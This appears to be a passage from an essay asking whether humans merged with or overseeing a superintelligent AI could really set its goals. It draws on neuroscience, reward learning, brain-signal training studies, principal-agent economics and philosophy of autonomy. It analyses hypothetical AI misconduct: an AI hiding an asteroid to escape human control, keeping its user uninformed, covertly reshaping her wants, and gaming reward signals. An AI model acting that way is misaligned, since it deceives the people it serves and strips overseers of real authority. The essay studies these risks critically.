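In an interview that aired the same month, Musk said it was hard to imagine humans controlling digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence, according to the technology outlet 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). He compared humans to chimpanzees, which cannot give people orders. He also thought AI might have little interest in ruling humans, just as people seldom interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. He hoped a curious AI would want humanity to continue and spread to other planets.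 On this view, people's future depends on what the AI finds interesting rather than on what people want.

The limbic analogy could be sound even if Musk had abandoned it altogether, so his changes of image do not refute it. He has also partly withdrawn the bootloader image, declining on the December podcast to reduce humanity to a bootloader, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026). He argued that humans have proved reliable on Earth, whereas digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable anywhere, so civilisation should keep humans as a safety net. That would give people a lasting job, but they could serve as a backup without being in charge of anything.

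## The case that it depends on how the layers are joined

People who hold the third view think humans might direct an AI much as the hypothalamus directs the cortex. But they attribute the hypothalamus's influence to one particular kind of connection between it and the cortex, and a fast link between a person and an AI would not automatically provide that kind of connection.

### Rewards instead of orders

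Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the most detailed account of this connection. As an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of largely innate circuits that produce reward signals and the reflexes that have to work from birth. The learning subsystem, which Byrnes estimates is more than nine-tenths of the brain, includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and amygdala. It does little that is useful at first and has to learn almost everything it does. This division splits the traditional limbic system, placing the hypothalamus in the steering subsystem and the amygdala and hippocampus in the learning subsystem.

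Suppose the woman is eating at the noodle place for the first time. Circuits in her brainstem and hypothalamus respond to the hot, salty, filling food, more strongly because she is hungry, and send a reward signal to the learning subsystem. Meanwhile, her cortex adds the restaurant to its model of the world, including its street, smell and queue. Other circuits in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, use whatever she is thinking about to predict the signals that the steering subsystem is about to send. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, for everything from goosebumps to crying. One predicts how rewarding a thought will turn out to be overall.

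The following week she wonders where to eat. She thinks of a restaurant where she once had bad soup, but the thought fades because its predicted reward is low. Then she thinks of the noodles. The predicted reward is high, so the thought lasts long enough to lead to thoughts about booking. In Byrnes's account, people plan this way, keeping or dropping thoughts according to their predicted reward. When she eats, the actual reward corrects the prediction.

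The correction is simple arithmetic, at least in its textbook form:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

Say her brain expects the noodles to be worth 2 and they turn out to be worth 5. The error is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, her brain adds a tenth of the error to its old estimate, giving 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3. A second bowl, just as good, raises the estimate to 2.57, and after ten bowls it is just under 4. These numbers are invented, but the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel the error term in formulas like this.

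Booking a table doesn't taste of anything, but in a standard method called temporal-difference learning, a step can gain value from the prediction that follows it. If booking starts at 0 and leads to a meal that her brain now expects to be worth 2.3, the estimate for booking rises by a tenth of the difference, to 0.23. After enough evenings, she will feel a small pull towards the booking app, which evolution could not have prepared her for.

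It is harder to explain how innate circuits could reward something as abstract as respect. The genome cannot specify which neurons will represent an admired colleague, because neurons take on that role only through experience. This puzzle stumped Sutskever. Byrnes has a hypothesis, and his best-developed example is laughter. He proposes that an innate circuit makes babies laugh when they notice a little danger but are basically safe, as when somebody tickles them. A Thought Assessor learns to predict when this will happen. Over the years it comes to respond to teasing and jokes, in which the danger is only social, even though the innate circuit has no representation of a joke.

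Songbirds offer some evidence that brains can reward themselves for things this elaborate. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to the remembered one. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Asterisk also cites studies of where drives arise as support for Byrnes's outline, but says the theory's details are far from validated.

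If the outline is right, Musk's version leaves out the most important part. In Byrnes's account, drives train the cortex rather than give it orders, and the cortex's own wants grow out of them. The woman's fondness for that noodle place is as much hers as any want could be, even though a few crude signals produced it. Byrnes therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat the two subsystems as rival agents, and compares them to interlocking gears in one machine.

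This would explain how the hypothalamus can have so much influence without understanding anything the cortex does. A clever servant can follow an order to the letter and still do something its owner would hate, but a servant whose tastes had developed from the owner's reactions would need fewer orders. It would also explain why the hypothalamus and cortex don't need much bandwidth between them. The reward for a bowl of noodles is little more than a single number, and it matters because it changes the system that receives it.

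### What would have to train the AI

Suppose the woman gets an implant that reads her hunger perfectly and sends it to an AI at a megabit per second. If a company has already trained that AI to sell as many expensive dinners as possible, her hunger is just useful information, like the weather. It helps the AI predict when she will agree to the tasting menu.

The limbic analogy requires the human's signals to change the values by which the AI keeps or drops its plans, as the hypothalamus's signals do in the cortex. An AI could read those signals well and still use them only for goals it already had, as a waiter on commission reads his customers' faces to sell them wine. The analogy needs an AI more like a father who learned to cook by watching what his children left on their plates, and whose idea of a good dinner changed as a result. Without that effect on the AI's values, the human is only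 connected to a cleverer system, however fast the connection.

AI companies already train models on human reactions without implants. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model then supplies the rewards that train the first model.

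A common version turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If they choose A less often, training brings the scores closer together. The reward model therefore works much like a Thought Assessor, since it learns to predict people's verdicts and the AI learns from those predictions.

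In this respect, a person paid to compare chatbot answers is closer to an AI's limbic system than anyone with a Neuralink implant. But the raters usually aren't the people who will use the AI. The company picks them, writes their instructions and decides how much their ratings count. Even if the training worked perfectly, the AI's standard for a good evening for the woman would come largely from strangers' reactions.

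### Brain signals as rewards

Some researchers have tried to replace the rater's click with a signal taken directly from the brain. In the work closest to the limbic analogy, *A Symbiotic Brain-Machine Interface through Value-Based Decision Making*, Mahmoudi and Sanchez (2011) used recordings from rats. They reported that activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward, helped predict whether a rat was likely to earn a reward. They designed a decoder, a program that turns brain activity into commands for a machine, to use the accumbens signal as feedback, so that the same brain would supply both the commands and the feedback on how well the machine had followed them. But the nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, which Byrnes puts in the learning subsystem, so the decoder would be learning from a prediction of reward and not directly from a drive.

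With people, researchers have mostly used error-related potentials, which are brief changes in the brain's electrical activity when somebody notices a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can detect them without the person doing anything. In the 2015 paper *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, people watched a device move instead of steering it, and their brains' responses to right and wrong moves trained it to reach a target. One of the devices was a robot that moved among 13 positions.

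Two years later, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used the same kind of signal to teach a robot what human gestures meant. They first tested seven people with a simulated robot and detected the signals with 91 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for mistakes and for correct moves. That was enough for the robot to learn to recognise the gestures and the action each one called for, and the researchers then tried a real robot.

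More recent experiments have set harder tasks. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles. A decoder used brain signals to estimate the probability that a person had perceived an error, and the arm's reward was one minus that probability, so an 80 per cent chance of an error gave a reward of 0.2. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent under a detailed reward that the researchers had designed by hand and zero when it was rewarded only for finishing the task and penalised for collisions. But the brain signals were recorded from 12 people as they watched a real robot make mistakes, so they were not reactions to the simulated arm.

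Giving the brain signal more weight in the reward did not always help. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a simulated robot succeeded 22 per cent of the time without the signal, 37 per cent when it had a moderate weight, and 14 per cent at the highest weight. The results varied so much that the best weight is uncertain, but a noisy signal can evidently outweigh a useful one.

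Zhuang and colleagues compared brain signals with ratings directly. Twenty people drove in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning, and their brains typically produced a burst of activity 300 to 500 milliseconds later. A neural network learned to predict from images of the road whether a scene would produce a strong burst, with 82 per cent accuracy. The researchers then penalised a simulated self-driving car for getting into such scenes. In the braking test, this car scored 79 out of 100, compared with 66 for a car trained on ratings and 16 for a car with only the ordinary rewards. In a test of left turns, the scores were 57, 49 and 45.

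The ratings took three people about ten hours and 2,000 comparisons. Scores varied widely, so the lead over ratings may not be real, but the lead over ordinary rewards in the braking test is harder to dismiss. Once the network could predict the bursts, the car no longer needed input from a human brain.

A burst of this kind reflects surprise and mental effort, and doesn't necessarily mean that the driver dislikes anything. Zhuang and colleagues decided to penalize the car for it. A driver who enjoys some excitement on the road might produce the same burst, and the car would still learn to avoid causing it.

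An experiment with blood flow shows the gap between a brain signal and a want even more clearly. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from the front of the brain in 21 people who had either watched a simulated robot or steered it. They trained a decoder to guess from the blood flow how good each of the robot's moves was. The robot learned faster when these guesses adjusted its estimates of what an action was worth, but adding them to its reward did little or nothing. The gains shrank when the researchers deliberately added noise to the guesses, which suggests that the brain signal contributed to the faster learning. But they had labelled a move as good if it was close to what a nearly optimal robot would have done, and they acknowledge that the participants may not have agreed with those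 labels.

In all the experiments with people, the researchers chose the goal in advance. Participants' brain signals helped a machine reach a target, carry a can or avoid a crash. A participant who wanted the machine to fail would have added noise to the data. Participants' only part in supplying goals was to judge what the machine did, and they judged it by the researchers' standard. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a review from May 2026, found 13 relevant studies, all in laboratory settings.

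So a signal from a human brain can train a machine, but no one has yet used such signals to give a machine a person's wants in general. An AI that learned from the woman's own reward signals would also have a dangerous incentive to produce them by any means it could.

### An interface that does some work

Tomer Barak, who advises a brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on AI, focuses less on training than on the interface between the two layers. In *Do We Still Need Scientists?*, Barak (2026) argues that humans would keep something like the limbic system's function because they have bodies, moral intuitions and a stake in what happens. He models the interface on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the brain's midline between the limbic system and the prefrontal cortex. By his account, the ACC detects conflicts between emotion and reasoning, learns which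 ones matter, and sends back signals that change the processing on both sides.

A chat window does none of this. "It transmits. The ACC computes," Barak writes. He worries that fluent AI answers slip past people's critical attention, so that one side dominates without anybody noticing that there was a conflict. A proper interface would keep a lasting record of a person's values and compare the AI's output with it. It would flag the subjects on which the AI is unreliable, slow things down when the stakes were high, and remember the occasions on which the person's intuition had turned out to be right. (Barak developed the essay in conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so he presumably had the problem in front of him.)

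This would help with some of the ways the human role could become nominal. If the woman asked her AI to keep her healthy and it settled on the quiet town with the good hospital, the interface would detect the conflict with her love of her bicycle and her friends, and would make her decide before the move. But the interface would have to understand the AI's plans well enough to spot the conflict, which is difficult if the AI is much cleverer than everything around it. If the interface were itself an AI, somebody would have to train it too. And if the main AI had the wrong goals, the interface would supervise it without correcting them.

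Barak supports the human role by citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where emotional signals meet reasoning. These patients became unable to make decisions, rather than more rational. This is a good reason to think that human reasoning needs something outside itself to rank its options. But an AI that developers have trained on rewards already has a way to rank its options, so it may not need humans for this.

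A proposal that builds on Barak's essay is closer to Byrnes's view. It starts from the idea that emotional signals in the brain affect which plans a person considers, not just how finished plans are judged. People's values should therefore shape an AI throughout its development, so that it stays accountable to the motives and feelings of the people it serves. On this view, training on ratings comes too late, after a model has learned most of what it knows, and its effects are likely to be brittle. This is the right part of the process to worry about, but the proposal leaves open how engineers would introduce human values earlier. It may also just move the difficulty, because somebody would still have to decide what the human signals should reward.

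### Whether evolution has already solved the problem

One optimist argued in 2017 that evolution had already solved a version of the alignment problem in the human brain. The cortex began as something like a tool that the older brain used for a few difficult tasks. Brains that let the cortex do more were more successful, so it gradually gained more freedom, eventually including willpower, which the optimist likens to a blank cheque. In this account, people today are in effect clever systems that a much simpler system trusts to act freely for part of the day.

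The argument's own examples are less reassuring. A man who keeps failing to go to the gym pays for a course in advance, so that the part of him that would rather stay home has no choice. In the 2017 argument, his counterpart is a benevolent AI that conceals an approaching asteroid until it is too late for humans to do anything but release the AI from their control. Other examples are people who make their work feel like a game or hide their phones from themselves. If the cortex is a success story for alignment, a successfully aligned AI might deceive and corner people for their own good. The man may be delighted with the result, but that opinion comes from his cortex.

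Critics of the argument also pointed out that evolution changed brains slightly from one generation to the next over a very long time, so rare and disastrous faults had a chance to show up before a new design became universal. AI developers, by contrast, compete to release new models every few months. The older system also did not design the newer one, so engineers have no earlier method to copy for building a cortex that respects the older system's wishes. And people, who are the older system in this analogy, might find it very hard to distinguish an AI that manages them kindly from one that manages them for some other purpose.

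The most serious objection, which applies equally to Barak, is that the two brain systems share a body, whereas an AI could carry on without humans. This affects the reward link in particular. If some distant ancestor's cortex could have set off the pleasure of eating just by imagining food, the animal would have eaten too little and left few descendants. Natural selection kept removing brains like that, so the link between drives and cortex never had to withstand every kind of interference on its own. An AI that learned to collect its rewards without helping the woman would not starve, and if she seemed content, the company might even sell more copies of it.

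Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, prefers to compare humans and AI to genes and brains. Genes are slow and perceive nothing, yet the clever brains they build mostly succeed in passing them on. Genes have this influence because they build the brain's reward circuits before it has learned anything. But the circuits may reward the wrong things. An early sea creature whose circuits rewarded swimming towards large animals with sharp teeth would have got better at doing so and been eaten. Today's animals descend from the ones whose circuits worked, after what Miller puts at quadrillions of failures. He takes this as a warning, because humanity cannot risk the same trial and error with AI.

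Contraception supports different conclusions depending on whether humans are compared to the limbic system or to genes. Sex without children is Musk's favourite evidence that the limbic system is in charge, but it also shows the limits of genes' control over the brain, because people can get the reward without reproducing. The hypothalamus controls behaviour more effectively than genes do, partly because it sends signals throughout a person's life, whereas genes set up the reward circuits in advance and cannot revise them in response to inventions such as the pill.

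People could end up in either position. If developers train an AI on human reactions and then release it with its goals fixed, its users are in the position of the genes, and have to hope that the training covered whatever comes up. To put the woman in the hypothalamus's position, developers would have to let her reactions keep training the AI for as long as she used it. She could then correct it when her life changed, but it would also have a lasting reason to influence her reactions.

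Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, offered a more hopeful precedent in 2025. He said he was becoming more optimistic about alignment because of the maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly control a far more intelligent and powerful mother. An essay in Asterisk suggests that Byrnes's framework could turn this into a research programme. Neuroscientists would work out which innate circuits make people want to help one another, and engineers would try to build something with the same effect into AI. The essay cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain does this might not carry over to a superintelligence.

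A baby can control its mother because evolution has equipped her brain to respond to its cries with concern. For Hinton's precedent to apply, an AI would therefore have to care about people, but nobody would need an implant. People would also have a rather small part. A baby gets hungry and can spit out milk, but its mother decides what it eats, where it lives and which of its wants to discourage. Babies grow up and take over these decisions, but people looked after by a superintelligence would have no obvious way to do the same, unless merging with it counted as growing up.

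## What it takes for someone to really set the goals

A baby whose cries get its mother out of bed may have more influence than an adult who approves an AI's reports without reading them, though the adult has legal rights that the baby lacks. Whether either of them is in charge depends on what being in charge requires, and people can disagree about that while agreeing on all the facts. Four conditions are worth testing:

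- Dependence: things would have turned out differently if the person had wanted something different.
- Authorship: the want arose in a way that leaves it the person's own.
- Understanding: the person can follow and judge what others do in their name.
- Refusal: when the person says no, the thing does not happen.

### Dependence

Musk's analogy relies almost entirely on dependence, meaning that the lower layer affects what the upper layer does. If the body needed water instead of food, the cortex would plan a trip to the tap.

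Philosophers who study autonomous weapons and self-driving cars give a more exact account. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a machine under human control has to track human reasons. They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A machine tracks someone's reasons if, across a wide range of circumstances, it would have acted differently had those reasons been different.

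One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It seemed to do well, but somebody worked out that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A dinner-booking AI could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the woman wants noodles on 98 evenings out of 100. A program that books noodles every night will match her wants 98 per cent of the time without using any information about them. Somebody would have to look at the other two evenings to find out whether her dinner depends on what she wants.

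The AI's choices must also follow the woman's wants rather than oppose them, since an AI that always booked the meal she wanted least would still depend on her wants perfectly. And they must depend on her in particular. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a machine should track, provided they are human. In their account, a system can be under meaningful human control while ignoring its operator, if it responds well enough to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. That makes sense for a missile, which should not respond to one soldier's bad mood. But if the AI half of a merged mind tracked the reasons of the company that built it, the pair would be under human control but not under the woman's.

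### Whose want it is

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people differ from other animals in having wants about their own wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he called these wants second-order desires. He was most interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients has a second-order desire but no such volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

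Frankfurt called a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He thought animals, small children and some adults were wantons. This is awkward for the limbic analogy, because the hypothalamus has no second-order volitions either. If people related to an AI exactly as the hypothalamus relates to the cortex, they would no longer be persons in Frankfurt's sense, at least in their role within the merged mind.

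In Frankfurt's view, people act freely when they act on the desire they want to act on. An unwilling addict, who hates his craving but gives in to it, does not act freely. A willing addict, who is delighted with his craving, does, even though he would have it either way. Pomona College lecture notes on the paper raise the question of whether it matters how a person's desires and second-order volitions came to agree. Frankfurt later wrote that how freely someone acts does not depend on the origin of the conditions that led them to choose.

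Two characters invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele make that hard to accept. De Marco and Cyr (2024) retell their stories in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but felt some reluctance, so he freely set out to get rid of it, and succeeded. Now he kills people and enjoys it. Sally was one of the gentlest people on Earth when she went to bed. While she slept, a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's, leaving her memory alone. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but when she thinks it over she finds that it fits everything she cares about, and she kills him that afternoon.

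Chuck and Sally both act on desires they are happy to act on, so both pass Frankfurt's test. Yet many people feel that Chuck's murder is his own and that Sally's isn't. Derk Pereboom's best-known case involves a much smaller intervention. Just before Professor Plum starts to reason about his situation, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. He then decides to kill somebody called White.

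Philosophers mostly use these stories to argue about whether anybody can be morally responsible in a universe where earlier causes fix everything that happens. Some accept that Sally is responsible. Michael McKenna points out that new parents and religious converts sometimes report changes nearly as drastic, which they neither foresaw nor controlled. In another version, a strange electromagnetic storm does to a woman called Natalie what the psychologists did to Sally. Natalie's case has no manipulator, so anger at one can't be the reason anyone excuses her too.

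The question about merged minds is narrower than the one about blame and easier to answer. We can see that Sally was not the source of the values she acted on without deciding whether she belongs in prison. John Martin Fischer has suggested that people's reactions to such cases are really reactions to a loss of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require, but autonomy is what matters here. Whether the change came from a storm or from other people also matters more here than it does for blame, because the psychologists chose Sally's values, whereas no one chose Natalie's new ones.

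Mele also tells the story in reverse. Scientists give Chuck a kind character, and he then does charitable deeds he would once have found unthinkable. Many people would give him no credit for them. By the same reasoning, an AI that secretly made someone more generous might benefit the world, but that person would not be the source of the generosity.

Wants can also stop being a person's own without anyone interfering. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used this as his model for adaptive preferences, which people adjust to what is available. Suppose the woman's AI is bad at getting tables at popular restaurants. After it fails a few times to book a noodle restaurant, she stops wanting noodles, without noticing why. The AI then satisfies every want she has, but only because she has lost the one it couldn't satisfy.

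Elster accepted that someone who knows a thing is out of reach might deliberately cultivate a taste for something else, which he called character planning. But he never found a clean way to distinguish this from what the fox does. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) considers possible distinctions. He argues that the problem can't be that the fox's change is unconscious, because people get hungry and sleepy unconsciously and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy. Nor can it be that the fox lacks second-order approval. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wants to be the kind of obedient wife who has no such feelings. Her second-order desire is the suspicious one, since it probably came from her upbringing.

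Colburn argues that covert influences undermine autonomy. An influence is covert if it explains why someone wants something only while they are unaware of the influence. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience come out wanting ice cream and thinking they want it for its merits. Once they learn about the frames, they either find another reason to want it or are left with an annoying craving. The fox is in the same position, because it could not keep believing that the grapes were sour if it knew that it believed this only because they were high up.

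This gives a fairly practical test for the AI that showed the woman dumplings because noodles would take it an hour and cost it £40. It could put that reason in a caption under the photographs. If she would still have wanted the dumplings after reading it, there is a decent case that the want is hers; otherwise there isn't.

Colburn proposes that autonomy requires freedom from covert influence, but leaves open whether that is enough. It seems not to be, because influence can work even when it is disclosed. Smokers can read on the packet what nicotine does and still crave it. Similarly, a sufficiently persuasive AI might tell people plainly how it is influencing them and still succeed.

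### Formal and real authority

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a person can be "in the loop" and still control very little. Their example is an operator whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) notes that supervisors now have to watch over systems that work far faster and at a far larger scale than they can.

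People need to understand what is done for them only where they might object to it. They don't need to understand the rest, just as they don't need to choose the screws when an architect designs their house. Even this limited understanding is more than Conitzer's ants could manage.

Economists have a model of what happens when the person with the right to decide knows less than their adviser. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board of directors but often little real authority.

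In the model, a boss and an employee are looking for a project. To begin with, neither can tell the projects apart, and for each of them at least one project would be a disaster, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss finds out everything about the projects with probability E, and the employee does so with probability e. If she knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he knows, he proposes his own favourite. She approves it, because on average it is worth something to her and doing nothing is worth nothing. How much it is worth depends on α, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of doing the research, the boss can expect:

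E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the woman is the boss and her AI is the employee, and that she knows the best option 5 per cent of the time and the AI knows it 95 per cent of the time. She decides in the 5 per cent of cases where she knows. The AI's proposal goes through when she doesn't know and the AI does, which is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent of cases. In the remaining 5 per cent or so, neither of them knows and nothing happens. She therefore has formal authority in every case but real authority in 5 per cent of them.

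The result for her depends mostly on α. She gets 86 per cent of what she would get if she always had her favourite when α is 0.9, and 23 per cent when α is 0.2. Without the AI she would get only 5 per cent. Even an AI that mostly serves somebody else therefore leaves her more than four times better off than she would be alone, so it makes sense for her to keep approving its proposals. Real authority can pass to the AI without force or deceit, while she remains rightly pleased with the arrangement.

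The model also shows how Musk's faster link might help. Suppose the link let her follow enough of the AI's work to know the best option half the time. Her share would rise from 23 to 60 per cent with α at 0.2, but only from 86 to 93 per cent with α at 0.9. Bandwidth helps most when the AI's interests are far from hers, provided that it lets her understand more of the AI's work and not just give orders faster. One drawback with human employees is that they put less effort into finding projects when their boss keeps overruling them. There is no obvious reason why software would do the same.

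More worryingly, the employee can gain by keeping the boss uninformed. Suppose he gets b when his preferred option is chosen and, on average, a fraction β of b when hers is. If she is well informed, she chooses her own preferred option and he gets β × b. If she is uninformed, he gets his way whenever he is informed, which happens with probability e, so he gets e × b on average. He therefore gains from informing her only if β is greater than e. For an AI that knows the best option 95 per cent of the time, β would have to be above 0.95. So the more capable the AI is, the more closely its interests must match hers before it gains by explaining itself. An AI with no stake in the outcome would not have this incentive, but one trained with rewards for selling expensive dinners would have a stake, whether or not it had any feelings about them.

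A person who knows very little still benefits from the right to refuse. Aghion and Tirole assume in their main model that the employee's preferred project never hurts the boss. If some of the projects he might propose would hurt her, she can withhold approval until he proves that his won't. This works only if she can check the proof. Someone who can't check anything must either approve whatever the AI suggests or go without dinner.

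To be of much use, the woman's refusal also has to come before the decision becomes hard to undo. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which an employee starts a project without asking and the boss can stop it later, but stopping it does some harm of its own. The boss will then step in only when the project would do more harm than stopping it, as happens when a legislature considers impeaching a president. If the AI has already sold the woman's flat, she can still object, but getting it back may cost more than she loses by moving.

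So far, α has stayed fixed. Aghion and Tirole mention that a boss might raise it by recruiting and training people whose aims are closer to hers. In a merged mind, changing the boss could also raise it. If the AI altered the woman until its favourite was always her favourite too, α would become 1 and the formula would give her 95 per cent of B, the highest value it can reach at these levels of knowledge. The formula would give the same value if the AI had instead learned to want what she wants.

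### Four kinds of AI

Some of the conditions can be met without the others, depending on what the AI does. One AI carries out the woman's instructions. Another acts on forecasts of what she wants, without asking her. A third takes a vague want, such as good health, and fills in the detail. A fourth changes what she wants.

| What the AI does | Dependence | Authorship | Understanding | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
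| Carries out instructions | Yes | As much as before | Usually | Yes, if she can stop it in time |
| Acts on forecasts | Yes, if a change in her changes the forecast | Yes, while she forms her wants independently | Only if she looks | Yes, if her objection overrides the forecast |
| Fills in vague wants | In outline | Of the outline, not the detail | Less as the options multiply | Yes, but she may have nothing better to propose |
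| Alters wants | On the new want, not the old one | No, if it works covertly or she cannot resist it | Possibly complete | Intact, but she has no wish to use it |

Even the obedient AI has to choose when her instructions conflict. Suppose the woman tells it on Monday never to order food for her after nine at night, then at half past nine on Thursday tells it to order a pizza. Frankfurt's theory suggests that it should obey Monday's instruction, if that expresses which of her desires she wants to act on. But an AI that always sided with second-order desires would keep Friedman's obedient wife doing the housework. There may be no general rule about which instruction is really hers, but she could at least set a rule herself by saying on Monday whether she may cancel the instruction later.

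An AI that acts on a forecast of what someone wants still depends on that person's wants, since a different want would have led to a different forecast and a different dinner. But the forecast can lag behind when the person's wants change. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine someone who decides to give up takeaways, while an AI that has learned from years of past behaviour keeps sending special offers and finally a pizza nobody asked for. The AI would probably catch up in time, but until then it makes the old habit harder to break. If the person gives in, the forecast comes true partly because the AI acted on it, so the AI is no longer only predicting what the person wants.

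When an AI fills in detail, much depends on how the woman delegated it. Besides tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require what they call tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes and still be responsible, because the crash traces back to a sober decision to drink before driving. Delegation can work in a similar way. If the woman told her AI to choose a town for her and had a fair idea of what sort of town it might choose, the move traces back to her even though she never compared the towns. The move doesn't trace back to her if she asked the AI to keep her healthy and had no idea that this might involve moving.

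Dependence fails as a test when the AI alters what a person wants. After seeing the photographs, the woman wants dumplings and gets them. If she had still wanted noodles at that point, the AI would have kept trying to get her noodles. Her dinner therefore depends on her wants just as it did before, even though the AI acted earlier to change what she wanted.

Making dinner depend on what she wanted before the AI got involved would not fix this, because an AI that followed that rule strictly would never let her change her mind. It would be like the machine that keeps sending pizza to somebody on a diet. People often change because of what others say to them, and a good assistant has to tell the changes it should follow from the ones it should not have caused. A rule based only on when she came to want something can't make that distinction. Making it requires some account of authorship, such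 as Colburn's, and a way for her to resist the AI's influence.

### "It's you"

Many advocates of merging would reply that manipulation takes two parties, and the AI layer Musk described to Wait But Why would be part of the person. If so, nobody manipulated the woman who stopped liking noodles. She changed her mind after weighing considerations that came from a part of herself, as she always has.

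In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with mild dementia who writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook. He always has the notebook with him, relies on it constantly and trusts what he wrote without checking. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the job of memory and should count as part of his mind. Not everyone agrees, but the case for counting an AI connected to the brain by a fast implant would probably be at least as strong.

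Clowes and colleagues point out that someone could change the address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while he sleeps. If the notebook is part of his mind, that person has changed what he believes, not just tampered with his property. Palermos, in *Mind my extended mind*, makes a similar point about malicious software on a laptop. So if the AI were part of the woman, anyone with access to it could manipulate her more directly.

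The reply also assumes that a part of someone can't work against them, and addiction shows that it can. An unwilling addict's craving arises in his own brain, but Frankfurt thought the addict could still meaningfully describe it as "a force other than his own". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who sees somebody in the street who needs help and believes she ought to go out, but can't. Her fear is as much a part of her as her kindness, but that doesn't make staying indoors her goal.

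People's wants can be entirely their own even when others have influenced them. If a woman's sister talks her out of smoking by telling her what it does to the lungs, she can check the facts and she can say no. Knowing that her sister meant to change her mind does not weaken the argument. Wants that people deliberately change in themselves can also be their own, since people who train themselves to like vegetables decide on the change before they make it. The same is true of Chuck, though his case is unpleasant.

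An addict lacks something different, the ability to refuse the drug and stick to that refusal. He may not have noticed, because he has never tried to refuse. He may have chosen to start, he may know exactly how the drug works, and if he is a willing addict he may approve of the result. Whether a change in someone's wants counts as changing their own mind depends on whether they could have found out what was happening and turned it down, and much less on whether the cause was inside or outside their head.

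*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that the "part of you" reply treats as one. The first is whether a device is part of how someone thinks. The second is whether it is part of the agent, which depends on whether the person is in control or subject to manipulation. The paper also gives a good example of what a successful merger might look like. Ilari is a young athlete with ADHD whose attacks of anxiety sometimes drive him to bully his teammates, though he tries hard not to. He gets a smartwatch that detects the signs of an attack, buzzes and reminds him to take steps to calm down, and his teammates find him much easier to be around.

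The watch strengthens a want that Ilari already had and approved of. He knows what it does, and he can take it off. It meets every condition, and an advocate of merging could fairly say that this is all they meant. But Telakivi and colleagues define devices of this kind as lacking autonomy. They would not call a person and a watch a collaboration, because only one of them is an agent. An AI that makes plans its owner couldn't make, and perhaps couldn't follow, is much more like a colleague than like Ilari's watch.

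Owning the AI's thoughts could also make a person responsible for its biases. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI to assess candidates and later learns that it discriminates against some of them. If the AI is a tool, much of the blame seems to fall on the people who built it. If it is part of Janet's mind, she looks responsible for the biased decisions, although she never chose the bias and couldn't see it.

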